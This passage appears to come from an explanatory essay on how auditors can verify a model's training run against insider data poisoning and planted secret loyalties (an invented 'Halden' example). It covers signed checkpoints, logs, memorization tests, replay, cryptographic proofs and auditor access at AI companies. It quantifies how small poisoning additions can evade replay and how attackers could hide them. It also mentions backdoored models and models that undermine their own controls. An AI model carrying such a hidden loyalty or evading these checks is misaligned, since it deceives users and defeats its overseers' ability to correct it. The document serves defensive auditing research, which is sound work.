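A search of the training data can clear a reference only if the auditor has all of the data. Suppose an employee of the developer added praise of Halden to the training run and kept it out of the records. The auditor would search the recorded data and find nothing unusual. So the auditor also needs evidence about how the developer made the model, and that evidence has to support four separate claims:

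1. The file is the checkpoint that the developer says it is. This is false if someone has replaced the base model with one loyal to Halden.
2. The checkpoint came from the declared training run. This is false if the developer documented one run and released a model from another.
3. Nothing undeclared went into that run. This is false if the employee added text.
4. The declared data and code were clean. This is false if the declared web crawl contained planted comments praising Halden.

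Each method supports only some of them:

| Method | Right file | Declared run | Nothing undeclared | Clean data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoints | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tamper-proof logs | Partly | Partly | Only for data that passes through the logged system | No |
| Memorization tests | No | Yes | No | No |
| Replay of training segments | No | Yes, for the segments replayed | Large additions only | No |
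| Cryptographic proof of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search of the declared data | No | No | No | Partly |

### Signed checkpoints and tamper-proof logs

To sign a checkpoint, the developer computes the file's checksum and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. If even one weight changes, the signature no longer matches the file.

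Checking the signature exposes a file swapped after signing, but not one swapped beforehand or by an attacker who can use the key. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several people to authorize each deployment, with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. They also want developers to recheck running models periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

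Signing is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed checksum to compare with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, gradients, settings, random seeds and training examples for each step, but expect this to need too much storage. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, so the weights alone would take 32 petabytes over 500,000 steps. A 32-byte checksum for each step would take 16 megabytes. But a checksum is useful only to someone who has the exact weights or can recreate them, and ordinary training is not exactly repeatable.

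The training data is easier to log because it can stay fixed. In a common design, each log entry has a checksum that also covers the previous entry's checksum. Altering an old entry changes every later checksum, so an outsider who kept a copy of the latest one can notice the change.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the data in write-once storage, with copies in several locations, and recording every filter or other transformation applied to it. For web text, the developer would record the address and the time of collection. Companies that sell training data would have to document who had handled it. The filters also need protection, since an employee could replace one with a weaker version. To detect this, the developer can plant samples known to be malicious and check that the filter removes them.

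If an employee sends text to the training machines by a route that isn't logged, the log will still look complete. To find out whether the log is accurate, the auditor has to compare it with the weights.

### Testing a training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check how a model was trained. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then tests whether training on that data would have produced those checkpoints.

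Without further rules, a transcript is easy to fake. The developer could claim that the starting weights just happened to equal the finished model. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public checksum function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a number the developer picks. Public random number generators use s to produce the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both unpredictably. The developer therefore can't train on one dataset and then construct an innocent one that would have led to the same model. An auditor who recomputes the starting weights would also notice tampered random numbers like those in Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoor.

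The full procedure has five steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint in the transcript is the model under audit.
2. Recompute the seed from the data, and check that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
3. For each segment, meaning the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints, draw a small sample of its text (such as 1 percent) and test whether the model memorized that text during that segment.
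4. Look for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error on held-out text.
5. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints.

Step 3 works because a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure the memorization of a piece of text d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

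In an honest transcript, M jumps at the checkpoint right after the model trains on d and then slowly declines. A fabricated checkpoint lacks this jump.

The researchers tried this on a fake transcript that joined two training runs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The weights jumped where the runs met, and the checkpoints after that point showed no memorization of text from before it. In another experiment, they hid the jump by inserting weighted averages of two checkpoints, but the averaged checkpoints failed the memorization test. The memorization pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters they tested, which is encouraging for using the test on frontier models.

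Checking memorization and data order takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training. Retraining one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments in step 5 adds another 5.6 percent.

The developer has to finalize the training data before training starts, so the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text. This limitation matters less when the reference is a base model, since pretraining normally uses existing text. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a first proposal that others should try to break, and don't claim the tests are provably secure.

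### The smallest addition that replay can detect

Memorization tests can't reveal undeclared text, because the auditor doesn't have that text to test. Replay can. The auditor starts from the recorded checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data declared for the next segment, and gets new weights Ŵᵢ. If the developer used exactly that data, Ŵᵢ should be close to the recorded checkpoint Wᵢ. The replay error compares the gap between them with how far the weights moved during the segment:

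error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / average of ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The replay error is above zero even for an honest developer, because training hardware does many additions in parallel and the rounding depends on the order in which they finish. Two identical runs therefore give slightly different results. The auditor has to repeat the replay to measure how large this difference normally is, then set a tolerance above it.

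Small additions can hide within that tolerance. Suppose a segment moves the weights by 10 units, and honest replays typically land 0.5 units from the recorded checkpoint. If undeclared text moves the recorded checkpoint by 0.2 units in an unrelated direction, the distance becomes

√(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54

which the auditor could hardly tell from ordinary drift.

The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2 was 5 percent of one segment, or about 25 million tokens of computer code. On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, they added a thirty-second of a segment, which is more text because Pythia's segments are longer. Replay detected both. They tried nothing smaller, so the true limit may be lower, but much less text is enough for a working poison:

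| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Smallest addition to GPT-2 that replay detected | 25 million |
| The 12,000 comments praising Halden (invented example) | 600,000 |
| The 250 documents that gave Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor | 420,000 |
| Planted text that moved Graf and colleagues' smallest base model by 9.5 points | under 290,000 |

The addition that replay detected is about 60 times as large as the backdoor documents. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

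The gap may be wider for modern models. If replay can detect only additions above a certain share of a segment, more text can go undetected in a longer segment. A thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining is about 5.9 billion tokens, and 5 percent of that is 295 million tokens, roughly 700 times as many as the backdoor needed.

The auditor also has to replay the right segment. If an employee added text to only one of 18 segments and the auditor replays three at random, the chance of including that segment is 1 in 6. If the employee added text to nine segments, the chance of including at least one rises to about 90 percent. A large addition to a single segment also moves the weights unusually far, so the auditor knows which segment to replay. A small addition doesn't, and spreading it across segments makes it even harder to detect by replay. Spread over 18 segments of the GPT-2 run, 600,000 tokens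 would make up 0.007 percent of each.

An attacker can also leave out as much declared text as they add, so that the segment has the expected length. Choi and colleagues' memorization test for missing text detected omissions as small as 5 percent of a GPT-2 segment, but an attacker adding 600,000 tokens to one segment would need to leave out only about 0.1 percent of it. The attacker might instead train with smaller steps than the transcript reports, so that the weights move less, or make small edits to the weights directly.

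Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor pick a segment of training and have the developer rerun it on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often so that the auditor can test shorter stretches.

Exactly repeatable training would help even more. The auditor could then compare checksums instead of distances, and a single undeclared sentence would almost certainly produce a mismatch. The 16-megabyte log of checksums would also become useful, because an auditor could recreate the weights at any logged step. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable training promising but in need of more research.

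### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would let the auditor verify the training without repeating any of it. The developer would publish checksums of the data, the code and the finished weights, along with a proof that running this code on this data produces these weights. The auditor could check the proof with far less computation than the training took. Some kinds of proof would also keep the data and weights secret.

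Training on undeclared text would be a different computation, so the proof would establish the second and third claims without a margin of error that attackers could exploit. The proof is hard to produce because the developer has to do extra computation for the arithmetic at every training step. In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged such methods too slow to be practical, so they used statistical tests and replay instead.

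### Accurate records of poisoned data

Suppose the 12,000 comments praising Halden are in a public web crawl, and the developer downloads the crawl in good faith. The developer logs every page, derives the seed from the data, trains exactly as declared and signs the result. Every check described so far would pass, and so would a cryptographic proof. The first three claims are all true, but the reference still favors Halden because the declared training data included the poisoned comments.

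Verified records are therefore most useful against insiders who add text secretly. Outsiders can poison public text without falsifying any record.

The records still help an auditor who is looking for poison planted in public data. If a search of the declared data finds none, the auditor can be more confident that the data is clean. If the search finds poisoned comments, the auditor can use the log to trace where they came from, which filters they passed and when the model trained on them. The developer can then remove the comments and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model saw them.

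That last option depends on the order of the data. Choi and colleagues use a seed to shuffle the whole dataset, which spreads planted comments evenly through the run, so a checkpoint from halfway through has already been trained on about half of them. For developers who receive their data in batches, the method allows a new seed for each batch. If a late batch were poisoned, the checkpoints saved before it would be free of that poison, and one of them could serve as a cleaner reference.

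### Three levels of security

How much of this a developer needs depends partly on what else it does to protect its models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that calls itself rough, describes three scenarios:

| | Audits the finished model | Prevents swaps of deployed models | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
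|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were in the position of Plan C. If so, an attacker wouldn't need to poison anything, because it would probably be easier to fine-tune a loyal model and swap it in for the deployed one after the audit. Even the first of the four claims would then be in doubt.

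Plan B closes that route, but the auditor then has only the model itself from which to detect a loyalty. Forethought expects that this won't be enough in the long run and would accept Plan B only while a company works toward Plan A. Under Plan A, defenders can filter the recorded data before training, or use it afterwards to decide what to test the model for.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems could do much of the engineering by then. But Forethought expects Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. These are judgments about how companies will behave, and no experiment supports them.

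The note also says that audits without access to a model's internals could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's experiments give reason to doubt this for narrow loyalties. If such audits already miss narrow loyalties, tracking the data is more urgent than the note implies.

Plan A could still fail if an attacker who can read the weights partway through training uses an improved form of subliminal learning to push the model toward a loyalty with harmless-looking text. The log would record that text as ordinary data. Forethought suggests treating data created during training with extra caution and using it only after checking where it came from.

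Banerjee and Aarne conclude that developers need several layers of defense, because each one misses something. They propose four:

- Infrastructure security, which includes signing and logging, makes secret changes harder.
- Data auditing looks for poison in the declared data.
- Model auditing looks for signs of compromise in the finished model.
- AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model while people use it, limits the damage if everything else has failed.

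They consider all four underdeveloped, and they expect many of the security measures to slow developers down enough to discourage adoption.

The case for layers is strong if they fail independently, but within one company they may not. An executive who can override the rules for signing checkpoints may also be able to alter the logs and choose who audits the data. Banerjee and Aarne propose separating the teams that build different filters, which makes it harder for one employee to understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this also concentrates power in the few people who do understand it. An auditor from outside the company would add a layer that the same executive doesn't control.

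### What outsiders can check on an open model

An outsider can investigate all four claims for a fully open model without the developer's cooperation. Choi and colleagues ran memorization tests on Pythia models they had not trained. They could do so because EleutherAI, which released Pythia, had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

Olmo 3, with its public data and checkpoints, is a larger test case:

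- To check that the file is the right one, an outsider can compute its checksum and compare it with the published one. If both come from the same website, someone who controls that site could have replaced both, so a signature or an older copy from elsewhere is better evidence.
- To check that the model came from the declared run, an outsider can use the memorization tests, provided the exact data order is available. Unless the developers derived the seed from the data, though, they could have chosen the starting weights, and the result would be weaker than under Choi and colleagues' full procedure.
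- To look for undeclared text, an outsider can replay segments.
- To look for poison in the declared data, an outsider can search it for names and slanted passages.

Replaying a short segment appears practical. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the four server nodes that Graf and colleagues used could repeat a thousandth of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's pretraining in about 5 or 6 hours. A successful replay would be good evidence against a large undeclared addition to that segment, but an addition of a few hundred thousand tokens could still go unnoticed.

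The records also don't cover how somebody else's model was trained. If part of the training data came from a model whose own training is secret, an outsider can read the text it wrote but can't check whether that model was compromised.

Openness can also help attackers. Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments would survive Olmo 3's data processing because the tools were public, and an attacker could run the same experiment. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer to keep filters confidential for this reason. But an auditor who can't see the filters can't tell whether one was deleting criticism of Halden. A developer could resolve this by showing the filters to selected auditors without publishing them.

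### What auditors of closed models can see

The public learns much less about closed models. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A reader might learn that a developer used Common Crawl, but not which pages the developer kept or whether those pages included comments about Halden. The developer also writes the summary, which gives outsiders no way to check it against the weights.

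Outside evaluators have had more access than the public. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. An evaluator with only that checkpoint has no reference to compare it with.

This began to change in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic considers training information too commercially sensitive to publish, so it lets evaluators examine confidential information and report their conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six METR researchers have internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment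 teams. This access might be enough to inspect early checkpoints and pretraining data, but it isn't clear whether the arrangement covers them.

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as details of model architectures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An auditor who verified a training run under similar terms might be able to announce that the reference had passed but not show why, so readers would have to trust the auditor.

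OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. At least one of these projects begins too late in training to find a loyalty implanted before the reference. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations.

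Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project. Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluation and internal use. Their access will be limited to an agreed scope. A secretly loyal model might undermine those controls, but a model that quietly recommends Halden would not. The project also isn't designed to trace a preference back to its source.

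NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as far more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise. As with Anthropic, it isn't clear whether any of the assessors can examine pretraining data or early checkpoints.

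An auditor working inside a company could nevertheless avoid two of the main obstacles to verifying a training run. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to reveal confidential data and weights, and the auditor to have hardware that can repeat part of the training. They suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with only checksums leaving it. An auditor inside the company could do this on the developer's own hardware, if both sides had confirmed that nobody had tampered with it. They could then publish the checksums, the number of segments replayed and the largest replay error without disclosing any training data.
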